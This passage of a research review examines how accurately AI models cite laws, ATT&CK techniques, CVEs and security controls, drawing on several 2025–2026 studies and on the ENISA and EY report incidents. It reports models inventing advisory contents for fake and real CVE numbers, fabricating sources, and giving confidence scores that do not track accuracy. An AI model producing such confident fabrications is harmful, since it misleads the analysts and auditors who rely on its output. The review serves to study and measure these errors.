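The benchmark checks whether a system named the expected articles, but not whether each article supports the sentence that relies on it. That would be hard to check because the references are in a separate list. A system that misdescribes a duty but lists the right article gets full marks for the reference. Virgolin and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.18) between correct answers and correct references. They chose not to measure whether answers were based on the text each system retrieved, because entrants would have had to reveal how their search worked.

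The benchmark also does not give a rate for fabricated citations. Citing an article that does not exist would lower the conciseness score as much as citing a real article that the answer key omits. Some of the omitted articles are relevant. In the question about logs, for example, GPT-5.5 lost marks for citing Article 12, which deals with record-keeping.

Some of the misses are also debatable, so an imperfect score does not always mean a wrong reference. One question asks what duties apply to AI systems that interact directly with people, and the answer key lists Articles 50.1 and 50.4. All 16 answers, two from each system, missed at least one of these. Pharos Labs gave only Article 50.1, which contains the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. Article 50.4 covers deepfakes and some AI-written text, which people can come across without interacting with any system.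 Another question asks whether a manufacturer must enter an industrial robot in the EU's database of high-risk systems. The key lists Article 71.1, on the database, while Pharos Labs cited Article 49.1, on the duty to register, and a lawyer could defend either choice.

### Naming attack techniques

Security analysts have a harder task when they use ATT&CK, because references to it seldom appear in the evidence. They have to recognise a behaviour in logs or prose and then find its code.

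Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, tested this on 45 reports from a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs malware and records what it does. Three models had to name the ATT&CK techniques that each report demonstrated, without a list of candidates. Each model ran three times on each report, and a technique counted only if it appeared in at least two runs. Two analysts had labelled the reports independently and settled their disagreements, which gave 254 technique labels. For comparison, the team also ran Sigma, an open library of detection rules. The percentages below follow from the counts in the study:

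| System | Techniques named | Matching the labels | Share of named techniques that match (%) | Share of labelled techniques found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 388 | 227 | 59 | 89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 303 | 201 | 66 | 79 |
| GLM 5.2 (open weights) | 260 | 186 | 72 | 73 |
| Sigma rules | 197 | 37 | 19 | 15 |

The models did far better than the rules, but 28 to 41 percent of the techniques they named did not match the analysts' labels. They also missed behaviour that the reports plainly recorded. All three models missed masquerading (T1036), which means disguising malware as something legitimate, although the analysts had labelled it in 21 reports. Vasan and colleagues do not specify how often the models missed it. For ten techniques, every model both named the technique where the evidence was absent and omitted it where the evidence was present.

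When a model named the right technique, it usually named the right sub-technique as well, so poor knowledge of the catalogue does not seem to be the main cause of the errors. Vasan and colleagues conclude that the models know the techniques but have trouble deciding whether a particular report warrants them. Most of these errors are therefore closer to misattribution than to misnumbering (see section 1). The code exists and has the right title, but the behaviour is not in the log, so an automatic lookup of the code (see section 9) would not catch the error.

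The labels are not perfectly reliable, because people also make mistakes with ATT&CK. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, Das, Banik and colleagues (2026) mapped behaviours in threat reports to ATT&CK by hand. Two researchers reviewed 147 of the mappings and dropped 9 and changed 25, or 23 percent of those reviewed.

### Earlier models and the wrong title

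Older models did much worse with published articles about attacks. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company, with 1,565 expert labels for attack behaviours. Only 28 percent of the labels GPT-4o assigned were correct, and it found 23 percent of the expected ones. The figures for OpenAI's o3-mini were 35 and 18 percent, respectively. Further training on the company's security data lowered both of GPT-4o's scores. These results are not directly comparable with those for the newer models because the material and the labels differ.

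In one error that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a model wrote "T1556.004: Bypass User Account Control". That code belongs to Network Device Authentication, a method of tampering with the login process on devices such as routers. Bypass User Account Control, which concerns a Windows security prompt, has the code T1548.002. Looking up the code and title together exposes the mismatch, but a reader would have to return to the original article to find out which one the model got wrong.

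An earlier experiment with GPT-4 found a fault that persists in newer models. For *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) removed a table of eight ATT&CK techniques from the end of a 2022 report on the hacking group Lyceum, then asked GPT-4 to identify the techniques from the text. It returned 11 codes, two of which were in the table. The researchers checked the other nine by hand and judged two valid and seven false.

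One of the seven was T1018, Remote System Discovery. When asked to justify it, the model answered that the report did not mention this behaviour, but that "many backdoors and malware engage in network reconnaissance". It treated typical malware behaviour as evidence about a specific attack. These figures come from a single report, which Saha and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem, so 7 out of 11 does not estimate GPT-4's overall error rate.

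### Vulnerabilities that do not exist

A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed software flaw. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, so one in the right format is easy to invent.

Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, used a script to generate 100 fake vulnerability ID numbers and confirmed that none appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. They gave ChatGPT these and 100 real numbers, and asked for each flaw's title, affected product, severity, publication date and description. ChatGPT produced a credible advisory for 97 of the fake numbers and 96 of the real ones. When asked whether the fake numbers were real or fake, it did not flag any as fake.

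"Credible" here means that one human rater found the advisory plausible and consistent, not that it was correct. When the researchers compared ChatGPT's descriptions for the 100 real numbers with the official ones, 95 were entirely unrelated and none were close. ChatGPT was therefore making up the contents of real entries almost as freely as those of fake ones. The test of invented numbers gets more attention in the paper, but this result matters more in practice because most of the numbers people ask about are real.

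The instructions made the problem worse by requiring ChatGPT to fill in the labelled fields and return no other text, which left no obvious place to express doubt. The test of invented academic references in section 2 had a similar flaw, since its prompt did not allow an empty list.

ChatGPT seemed to do much better in the opposite direction, returning the right CVE number for 94 of 100 real advisories. However, the sample record that Abdullah and colleagues print has the number on its first line. If the input included that line, ChatGPT only had to copy the number.

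### From a missing article to a wrong paragraph

Errors in citing a law range from an article that does not exist to the wrong paragraph of the right article. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, worked with legal practitioners to define 27 types of error for systems that research Chinese law. Four of them concern the choice of authority, and a fifth concerns how a system quotes it. These are the examples they use to define them:

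| Type of error | Example | Term in section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source fabrication | Citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles | Fabricated citation |
| Wrong content or application | Citing Article 1062 as the rule on joint marital debts, when it governs joint marital property | Misnumbering |
| Wrong rank | Using a local regulation to override a higher-ranking statute | None |
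| Wrong level of detail | Citing paragraph 2 of Article 142 instead of paragraph 1 | Misnumbering |
| Quoting out of context | Stating when a loan contract is formed, without the words "between natural persons" | Citation overreach |

A program that knows the length of the Civil Code can catch the first error. Catching the mix-up over marital property requires the text of the article, and catching the mistake in Article 142 requires someone to compare its paragraphs. With the error of rank, the system may cite both texts accurately and still be wrong about which one prevails. Security writers can make the same kind of mistake, for example by treating voluntary guidance as if it could override a contract or a law.

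Zhou and colleagues then tested 18 combinations of models and research software. Most had access to a tool that returns the full text of an article when given its number. Even the best combination made at least one error in 89 percent of attempts. That figure covers all 27 types of error, including overlooked facts and missed deadlines, so it is not the rate of bad citations. The questions were also unusually hard. Of those with a fixed answer, the team kept only the ones that six other models had failed on all four attempts.

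On questions the systems answered correctly, an average of 68 percent of attempts still contained an error about the law or its application. The link between answers and references was also weak in the EU AI Act test, so a correct conclusion gives little assurance that the articles cited for it are correct.

### Why numbers go wrong

A model that half remembers a control can often describe it adequately in other words, but it has to recall the identifier exactly, because identifiers are mostly arbitrary. The prefix of PM-06 at least indicates the Program Management family, but nothing in "T1556.004" suggests network devices, and the similar-looking T1548.002 means something unrelated. Chen and colleagues found a similar confusion, in which a model reported a commit ID, which labels a saved version of a program's code, as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 letters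 and digits.

Obscure entries are probably harder to remember than common ones. According to Saha and colleagues, 388 of the 839 techniques and sub-techniques in the April 2024 version of ATT&CK had no link to any known group of attackers. Threat reports are unlikely to mention these often, so models have little text from which to learn their codes. Names can also be ambiguous. ATT&CK has two techniques called Rootkit, one for business networks (T1014) and one for industrial control systems (T0851).

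Paywalls may also contribute to these errors, since models probably learned about ISO/IEC 27001 mainly from paraphrases. None of these studies compares a paywalled standard with a free one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The best-documented cause is renumbering. When a publisher issues a new edition, old references remain in millions of documents, including those used to train models. The same number can then have two meanings:

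| Reference | Earlier meaning | Later meaning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (2021 proposal) | Procedure for general-purpose models with systemic risk (2024 law) |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2023 edition) | Excessive Agency, meaning that an application can do more than it should (2025 edition) |
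| ISO/IEC 27001, A.6.2 | Mobile devices and teleworking (2013 edition) | Terms and conditions of employment (2022 edition) |

The transparency duties are now in Article 50 of the AI Act, and Sensitive Information Disclosure is now LLM02. ISO's list of controls changed much more, from 114 controls in groups A.5 to A.18 in the 2013 edition to 93 in groups A.5 to A.8 in the 2022 edition. A reader who looks up an old reference to A.9.2.1 will notice the problem because that number no longer exists. The mistake is much easier to miss with an old reference to A.6.2, which is now the number of a control on a different subject.

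ATT&CK changes about every six months, and each version can add, deprecate or remove entries. The part that covers business networks had 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques in version 15.1, from April 2024. Das and colleagues count 222 and 475 in version 19.1. A model cannot have learned an entry's code in training if the entry was added after its training data ends.

A law's content can also change while its numbering stays the same. The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and introduced new deadlines and prohibitions. Virgolin and colleagues tested systems until about the middle of August, but their answer key follows the law as it stood on 1 May. A system that searched the web and correctly applied the amended law could have lost marks for it.

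### Measuring invented identifiers

A test can measure how often models invent identifiers only if the model has to supply the identifier itself. Some tests provide it instead. Das and colleagues, for example, also asked four models to judge existing ATT&CK mappings and included the official definitions in the prompt. The models did not have to recall any codes, so their high scores do not show that they remember codes well.

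Other tests do require codes but combine all errors in one score. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well their small security model extracted attack techniques, using 60 items from CTIBench, a benchmark for threat analysis. Its F1 score, which combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of expected answers found, was 49 percent, up from 39 percent before a final stage of training that rewarded correct answers. An invented code lowers this score as much as a real code for the wrong technique. If a prompt also lists all the valid codes, the score does not measure how often the model invents them.

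The number of wrong identifiers a model gives depends on how many it has learned and how often it guesses at the rest. Suppose someone asks two models for 100 control numbers. The first has learned 90 of them and guesses at 60 percent of the rest, so it gives about six wrong numbers. The second has learned only 60 but guesses at 5 percent of the rest, so it gives about two. A person has to fill in the 38 numbers the second model leaves out, but can see which ones are missing. The first model's six errors are harder to find because they look exactly like its 90 correct answers.

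## When the entries are real, how accurate are AI-written control mappings?

A mapping can name two real entries, number both correctly and still be wrong to pair them. In the few existing tests, the better models matched the answer key in roughly 80 to 90 percent of cases. They did much worse with closely related controls, with recent documents, and when they had to decide whether a written safeguard fully meets a requirement. Most of the answer keys rest on one person's judgement, and most of the models tested are no longer the strongest available.

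### Five tests of one mapping

Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, put one AI-written mapping through five tests and published the results with the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. The mapping covered 20 of the 243 controls in CSA's AI Controls Matrix. It linked them to FAIR-CAM, a scheme from the FAIR Institute that sorts controls by what they do about risk. FAIR-CAM has three domains:

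- *Loss event controls* prevent, detect or respond to harmful events.
- *Variance management controls* identify and correct weaknesses in other controls.
- *Decision support controls* cover governance and set expectations.

CSA's matrix instead sorts controls by subject, which makes them harder to map to FAIR-CAM. A control telling a company to "define policies for training pipeline security" is listed under model development in the matrix. It belongs under decision support in FAIR-CAM, because a policy sets expectations but does not itself stop an attack. A model may classify it as prevention if it relies only on the words "training pipeline security".

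The model, which Voicu does not name, received a description of each control and returned a domain, a subdomain and a function. These were the results:

| Test | Question | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Does the model agree with a human expert? | Kappa of 0.847 | Pass |
| Consistency | Does every label exist in FAIR-CAM, in a valid combination? | No violations of 82 rules | Pass |
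| Convergent validity | Does the mapping match one derived from published crosswalks? | 7 of 11 controls | Fail |
| Adversarial discrimination | Can the model separate controls that are worded alike but do different things? | 3 of 8 pairs | Fail |
| Stability | Does the label stay the same when someone rewords the control without changing its meaning? | 79 percent | Marginal |

The model invented no categories. Invented categories are the easiest of these errors to eliminate, since a program can check every row of a mapping against the list of valid labels. The other four results need more interpretation, starting with the statistic in the first row.

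### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The chance figure depends on how often each rater uses each label. If two raters each randomly put 60 percent of controls in one category and 40 percent in another, they will agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent, of the controls.

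Voicu recommends kappa because plain accuracy can flatter a model. If 60 percent of controls belong to one category, a program that always picks that category scores 60 percent without reading anything, and its kappa is 0. The article then goes wrong in its illustration, which pairs this example with the warning that an accuracy of 85 percent can hide a kappa of 0.4. With a 60/40 split it cannot:

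| Split between two categories | Chance agreement | Kappa at 85 percent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.52 | 0.33 / 0.48 = 0.69 |
| 85/15 | 0.745 | 0.105 / 0.255 = 0.41 |

A kappa near 0.4 requires about 85 percent of the controls to fall in one category. A kappa of 0.4 means that the raters achieved 40 percent of the possible improvement over chance, so the article is too harsh in calling it "barely better than a weighted coin flip".

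### One expert and three runs of the same model

Voicu's headline result for coherence is 0.924, which is higher than the one in the table. It is a Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for more than two raters. The four raters were one human expert and three runs of the same model. They make six pairs, three of which compare the model with itself. If the three runs gave identical answers, those pairs would each have a kappa of 1. The other three would each have 0.847, and the average of all six would be 0.924. Fleiss' kappa is not calculated by averaging pairs, but the two methods give similar results when raters use each label at similar rates. The headline figure therefore seems to be higher because it includes the model's agreement with itself.

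The lower figure, 0.847, compares the model with a person. With three domains used roughly equally, it corresponds to agreement on 18 of the 20 controls, and one more disagreement would lower it to about 0.78. Voicu suggests that 20 to 30 well-chosen controls are enough for a reliable kappa, but with so few, a single debatable label changes the result noticeably. The article also describes 0.847 as better than many expert panels achieve on ambiguous tasks. That may be true, but those panels were doing different tasks, and no second expert classified these 20 controls.

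For the third test, Voicu followed two published crosswalks in sequence, the first from CSA's matrix to the CIS Controls (a list of safeguards from the Center for Internet Security) and the second from the CIS Controls to FAIR-CAM. Eleven controls could be traced through both. The model's label matched the crosswalks' result for seven of them, with a kappa of 0.463. Voicu attributes the four mismatches to ambiguity in how the crosswalks interpret the same control.

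The two-step route may also be at fault. One control can overlap with a second, and the second with a third, even if the first and third have nothing in common. The human expert might have failed this test too. If the expert and the model disagreed on only two of the 20 controls, the expert must have agreed with the model rather than the published path on at least two of the four mismatches. The failed test is therefore weak evidence that the model was wrong.

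### Assessing a threat and resisting it

The result for similar wording is more worrying. Voicu tested the model on eight *minimal pairs*, each made up of two texts that share most of their words but differ in one respect that should change the label. Each pair contrasted a control that assesses a threat with one that resists it, and the model told the two apart in only three pairs.

Suppose one company tests its AI model every quarter to see whether manipulated inputs can fool it, and another filters out manipulated inputs before they reach the model. Both controls mention AI models and manipulated inputs, but only the second blocks those inputs. If a mapping lists the quarterly test under prevention, that table cell is a case of citation overreach, because the label credits the control with more than its text supports. A risk manager who counts the controls in the prevention column will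 then include a protection that the company doesn't have.

The opposite mistake, treating a filter as an assessment, would understate the company's protection. Voicu does not say how many of the five failures went in each direction. With only eight pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 9 to 76 percent. Voicu also asserts that human reviewers would notice the difference immediately, but reports no human results on the pairs.

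Two other results help explain the failure. The model detected every edit meant to change a label, such as replacing "establish policies and procedures" with "implement automated configuration scanning". Such edits change much of the vocabulary along with the meaning. But about one in five rewordings that kept the meaning also changed the label. Both results are consistent with a model that relies heavily on wording. With a paywalled standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, the mapping may therefore depend on whose paraphrase a user pastes in.

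### Choosing the right entry

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, reports a larger test. Mariyanayagam gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 descriptions of 93 security risks. For each risk, the models had to name the matching control in ISO/IEC 27002, the standard that explains the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. They also had to name the matching clause in the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA's June 2025 guidance on NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. An expert at Stratsys, a Swedish maker of compliance software, had chosen one correct answer from each document for each risk.

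Each model did the task once from memory and once with retrieval, when it had to choose from five entries that a search had found:

| Model | Method | Correct ISO control (%) | Correct clause of NIS2 guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Memory | 43.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Retrieval | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Memory | 86.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Retrieval | 84.9 | 35.5 |

Retrieval nearly doubled GPT-5.1's score on the ISO controls but made no real difference to Claude's, presumably because Claude could already recall the controls well. Without retrieval, neither model could produce any correct clauses from the newer guidance.

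When GPT-5.1 chose the wrong ISO control from memory, it usually chose one from the right group. Mariyanayagam gives these answers half credit in a second, weighted score. But the groups are broad. The thesis's example of a near miss is A.8.24 (cryptography) in place of A.8.25 (secure software development), which an auditor would treat as a wrong mapping.

The search found the right ISO control for 96 percent of the risks and the right NIS2 clause for 63 percent. When the right entry was among the five candidates, the models picked it 83 to 89 percent of the time for ISO but only 53 to 56 percent of the time for NIS2. Search failures therefore explain only part of the poor NIS2 scores. Either the models also chose badly among the candidates, or some of their choices were defensible but counted as wrong because the answer key listed only one clause per risk.

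To support its answer key, the thesis reports a kappa of 1.00 between a second expert and the automatic scoring of 120 outputs on ISO controls, and 0.97 on the NIS2 guidance. It treats these figures as indirect agreement between the two experts. But the second expert judged whether each predicted clause matched the key. Two experts would agree that A.8.24 does not match A.8.25 even if they would have chosen different controls themselves.

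The risks may also have been easier to map than those in an ordinary risk register. There are 93 of them, the same as the number of controls in the standard, and they divide among its four groups exactly as the controls do (37, 8, 14 and 34). This suggests the expert wrote or selected one risk per control, in which case the wording of a risk could hint at the answer.

### Labelling the relationship

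Choosing the right pair still leaves the question of how the two entries relate. Ren (2025), in *Comparing and Contrasting Security Standards Using Large Language Models*, tested this with an unusually good answer key. Software matched each of the 298 main controls in Revision 5 of SP 800-53 with the most similar controls in Revision 4. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, then labelled the relationship as agreement, subset, superset, disagreement or incomparable, and explained its choice. NIST had published its own record of the changes between the two revisions, and Ren marked all 298 answers against it:

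| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 250 |
| Correct explanation, wrong label | 20 |
| Important details missing | 20 |
| Change misrepresented | 8 |
| Invented details | 0 |

The model was right 84 percent of the time. The 20 answers with the wrong label deserve attention despite their small number, because most crosswalks print only the label. In Ren's example of this error, the model correctly explains that one control contains more specific guidance than another, but then labels the first a subset of the second. A reader who saw only the label would wrongly conclude that a company meeting the second, narrower control had also met the first.

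The model made some errors by reading too literally. The current discussion section of PE-15, the SP 800-53 control on water damage, describes protection that "primarily applies to" places such as data centres and server rooms. The 2005 version doesn't have this phrase. The model took the phrase as a restriction and labelled the current control as narrower. Ren reads it as an explanation and considers the current control broader. Overreach usually involves dropping a qualifier, but here the model gave one too much weight.

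The official record covers only the latest pair of revisions, so for three older revisions Ren judged a sample of 20 comparisons each by reading the controls, and found 34 of the 60 fully correct. Accuracy may have dropped because the texts differ more or because the marking method changed. Ren also notes that NIST's record may have been in the model's training data, although the model found some real differences that the record omits. Accuracy would probably be lower than 84 percent for a crosswalk between two unrelated frameworks, because two revisions of one catalogue share much of their language and numbering.

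### Deciding whether a requirement is met

Mariyanayagam also tested whether the models could judge how fully a safeguard meets a requirement. A third of the 93 risks came with no safeguard, a third with a partial one and a third with a full one, and the models had to answer "not covered", "partially covered" or "covered".

The thesis's abstract reports a score of 98.9 percent for GPT-5.1 with retrieval, under a relaxed rule that accepts neighbouring verdicts. Its strict score was 65.6 percent. The model never answered "covered", so it misjudged all 31 risks that had a full safeguard. The results for each group imply that the relaxed rule gave credit whenever a model distinguished some coverage from none. That is not hard, because the records for uncovered risks had no safeguard text. A program that answered "not covered" when the safeguard field was empty and "partially covered" otherwise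 would have scored 100 percent on the relaxed rule and 66.7 percent on the strict one. No combination of model and method beat either score.

These errors understated coverage, with the models reporting gaps where the expert saw none. Mariyanayagam considers this the safer kind of error in compliance work, which is reasonable for a single audit. But a company can't use a tool that almost never rates anything as "covered" to determine when its compliance work is finished.

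Smaller models can fail in the opposite direction. In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models that run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, as a small company might want. The models read excerpts from three organisations' real security policies and judged whether each set met each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002. The answer key came from certified auditors, who had passed 21 controls in one set, 55 in another and all 93 in the third.

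The best model, Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 75.0 percent and a kappa of 0.528. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the model's success rates on controls that the auditors passed and on controls that they failed. If the scores pool all three sets, those rates would be about 92 percent and 58 percent, and the model would have approved around four in ten of the gaps that the auditors found.

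Mistral, another of the eight, shows why kappa is useful. It agreed with the auditors on 65.6 percent of verdicts, but its kappa was 0.109. The auditors had passed 169 of the 279 controls, so a program that always answered "conforms" would have agreed with them on 60.6 percent.

Negi and colleagues attribute one kind of false approval to both the models and the prompt, which placed the text of each ISO requirement next to the policy excerpts. Several models mistook the requirement for part of the policy. Gemma 3n, for example, reported that a policy covered data masking (hiding sensitive values in a dataset) when only the standard mentioned it. In effect, the model cited the standard as evidence that the company complied with it. Separating the two texts more clearly might help. Even a correct verdict in this test concerns only what the policy says.

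### Rating risk from a supplier's answers

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, studied a later step, rating risk from a supplier's answers about its controls. They wrote 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, with answers from an imaginary supplier. Fifty professionals and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated each answer from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). The models' ratings averaged 1.94, and the professionals' averaged 3.60.

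Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the scenarios have no correct rating. The people's ratings also varied widely, with an average standard deviation of 2.44, which is larger than the gap of 1.66 between people and models. Only 21 of the 50 people gave information security as their field, and most of the others worked elsewhere in technology. The models and the people ranked the scenarios similarly, with a correlation of 0.81.

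The study does show that people and models give different weight to a supplier's statement. One answer said that a secure configuration process was in place for all systems and that staff reviewed it every quarter. People rated the risk at 3.7 on average, while the five models gave between 0.6 and 2.2. Perhaps the models took the statement as proof that the control works, while the people, who have seen such questionnaires before, discounted it, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

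### Confidence scores

Without an answer key, a study may rely on the model's own ratings of its mappings. In *ACE*, Ceesay, Sahay and colleagues (2026) built a system that maps alerts from a network monitor to controls in SP 800-53. GPT-4.1 describes the alert in words, a search retrieves the three controls with the most similar text, and GPT-4.1 gives each control a confidence score between 0 and 1. In a test with eight simulated attacks, the system mapped 100 percent of the alerts, with an average confidence of 0.87. Ceesay and colleagues interpret this average as a sign of strong alignment between threats and controls.

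Neither number measures correctness. The search always returns three controls, so every alert gets a mapping. One of the eight "attacks" was a ping, a routine check of whether a computer responds, and it also got three controls. The 0.87 is GPT-4.1's rating of the results. The researchers also considered whether the mappings were plausible for each type of alert, but a language model's mappings look plausible even when they are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that confidence is only a proxy for quality and that future work should include ratings from expert analysts.

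Ceesay and colleagues also ran an LLM judge, which gave perfect scores for relevance and faithfulness but a hallucination score of 0.67. They attribute the hallucination score to the known limitations of LLM judges, but those limitations would apply equally to the two perfect scores.

Other studies give little reason to trust a model's confidence. In the Chalmers experiment, the median confidence score was 9 out of 10 for both models, with and without retrieval. GPT-5.1 gave 49 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 7 when working from memory, and 18 with retrieval. Its scores tracked its accuracy somewhat better with retrieval, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.35 from memory. Negi and colleagues examined sample answers and found scores of 30 with verdicts of nonconformity and 90 or 95 with verdicts of conformity, so the scores only repeated the verdicts as numbers.

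An LLM judge and an expert can also rate the same text differently. Mariyanayagam had Claude compare two versions of GPT-5.1's recommendations for fixing gaps under the ISO standard, and Claude chose the version written with retrieval in 81 percent of cases. The human expert gave the two versions almost the same average rating, 4.55 and 4.45 out of 5.

### Why there is no agreed answer key

Voicu points out that no trusted body has issued an authoritative crosswalk from CSA's matrix to NIST's framework. The reference answers that do exist are narrow in scope. NIST's change record compares two revisions of one catalogue. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group, publishes a crosswalk from 470 ATT&CK techniques to controls in SP 800-53. Radaideh and Khreis (2026) treat this crosswalk as the correct answers in a student project described in *SMSI*. Part of their system looks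 controls up in the same crosswalk, so the precision of 1.0 they report for that part is guaranteed and does not show whether the crosswalk is right.

Experts have good reasons to disagree about the rest. The relationship between two entries can depend on the mapper's rationale (see section 1). Frameworks also divide the subject differently, one by topic and another by function, so an entry in the first may belong in several places in the second. Scoring against a key that allows only one answer therefore counts reasonable disagreements as errors.

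None of these studies measured how large that difference is. Voicu had one human rater. At Stratsys, one expert wrote the key and another compared outputs with it. Negi and colleagues report no second opinion on the auditors' verdicts. Unless two or more experts map the same controls separately, we can't tell whether a kappa of 0.85 is mediocre or as good as the task permits. Voicu argues, using a hypothetical panel, that if analysts reach only 0.65 with one another, it makes no sense to demand 0.90 from a model.

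The results are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent models named in any of the mapping tests are GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both are older than the versions that other researchers tested on attack techniques and the EU AI Act (see section 3). Negi and colleagues chose small models on purpose. One model's results are also not a safe guide to another's, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.1 on the same ISO questions from memory. The only published figure for separating an assessment from a defence is three pairs out of eight, from an unnamed model, and newer models may well do this without difficulty.

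## What went wrong in published security reports and policy papers?

Most publicly known citation errors involve sources that nobody can find. In tests, models that search the web usually cite pages that open, but those pages often lack the cited fact (see section 2). This difference probably reflects how people discover errors more than which errors are common.

### ENISA's footnotes

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) is the yearly threat overview from the EU's cybersecurity agency. It analyses 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly using open sources. According to the report, its footnotes link to primary sources "as much as possible", so readers who doubt a claim depend on those links to check it.

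According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which retells an investigation by the magazine Der Spiegel, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were wrong. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, had found some passages unconvincing and clicked on the links. A second ENISA report, published a month later, also had false references.

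Web pages move and disappear, so a 5 percent error rate doesn't by itself point to AI. A stronger clue was a link to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group. The address contained "APT29", a common name for the group, but Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard. hatr, a reporter who covered the story, pointed out that Microsoft is particular about such names.

ENISA admitted "deficiencies" to Der Spiegel. It blamed human error and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports* loosely rewrites the magazine's article. It adds that the AI accidentally changed the links and that ENISA stood by the content.

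This explanation would fit the Microsoft link. ENISA's text calls the group APT29, so a model making names consistent could also have changed the name in the address, breaking the link. The source would then be real and only its address wrong, which is closer to misnumbering than to fabrication. heise describes the sources as fabricated, but a dead link alone can't establish that.

ENISA later issued a corrected version, numbered 1.2. Its log has two entries, dated December 2025 and January 2026, and both read only "References edited", with no record of which notes changed or why. There are still 492 notes, so ENISA seems to have replaced addresses without removing any notes. Two notes in the passage on APT29 now link to a Microsoft post with "midnight-blizzard" in its address, and one of them may have replaced the bad link.

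Some notes in version 1.2 still look doubtful. Note 247 is cited for a statement that APT29 had resumed sending diplomats fake invitations to wine tastings, but its address belongs to a security company's post about Russian groups that abuse Microsoft's device-code login. Note 238 is cited for a statement about attacks on telecommunications infrastructure by APT28, another Russian group, but its address describes pro-Russian attacks on French local authorities. A page can cover more than its address suggests, so neither mismatch proves an error. A check for dead links wouldn't flag either note as long as the pages open.

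In the next edition, ENISA (2026) said that it had used AI only to help collect and process data, and that experts had reviewed the results. It also said that all cited references were accessible at publication. That rules out the error that embarrassed the agency, but an accessible page may still not support the sentence that cites it.

### EY Canada's loyalty report

In late 2025, the Canadian arm of the consulting firm EY published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes such as airline miles programs. The report listed two partners and a senior manager as authors. EY withdrew it in May 2026, after GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* described the problems with its sources. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and invented citations, so it profits when such cases attract attention.

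News reports confirm that EY withdrew its cybersecurity report. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* quotes EY as saying that it takes accuracy seriously and is committed to responsible AI use. EY also said that it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that the work was not for a client. In the quoted statement, EY neither confirmed nor denied that a model wrote the text. All the error counts in the news reports come from GPTZero.

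News reports differ on how many of the 27 cited sources were faulty. Computing reports that 16, or 59 percent, were fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reports that "more than 70 per cent" were made up or referenced incorrectly, which means at least 19. GPTZero's own article gives neither figure, but says that more than half of the titles don't match real sources and almost all of the web addresses are broken or fake. The figure of 16 is consistent with GPTZero's statement about titles, and the higher figure could also include real sources with bad addresses, but neither news report explains its count. The safest reading is that at least 16 of the 27 references had something wrong with them.

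GPTZero uses the label "hallucinated" broadly, applying it both to a Gartner document that does not exist and to a TechCrunch link that opens a general page of articles on loyalty programmes. It concedes that BleepingComputer may have removed one missing article. Link decay probably does not explain so many failures in a report less than a year old, but it could explain some.

The most revealing error is a number that changes meaning:

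| Page of EY's report | What $200 billion measures | Source listed in EY's table |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The value of all loyalty points worldwide | A 2023 Forbes article, with a broken link and a title GPTZero could not match |
| 10 | The value of unredeemed points only | A 2022 McKinsey report that does not exist |

Page 4 also says that 30 to 50 percent of points go unused. If all points are worth $200 billion, the unused ones are worth $60 billion to $100 billion. If the unused ones alone are worth $200 billion, the total must be between $400 billion and about $670 billion. A reader could spot this contradiction without opening any sources. The phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy" appears in a real Forbes article from 2020, so the first reference may be a garbled citation of that article.

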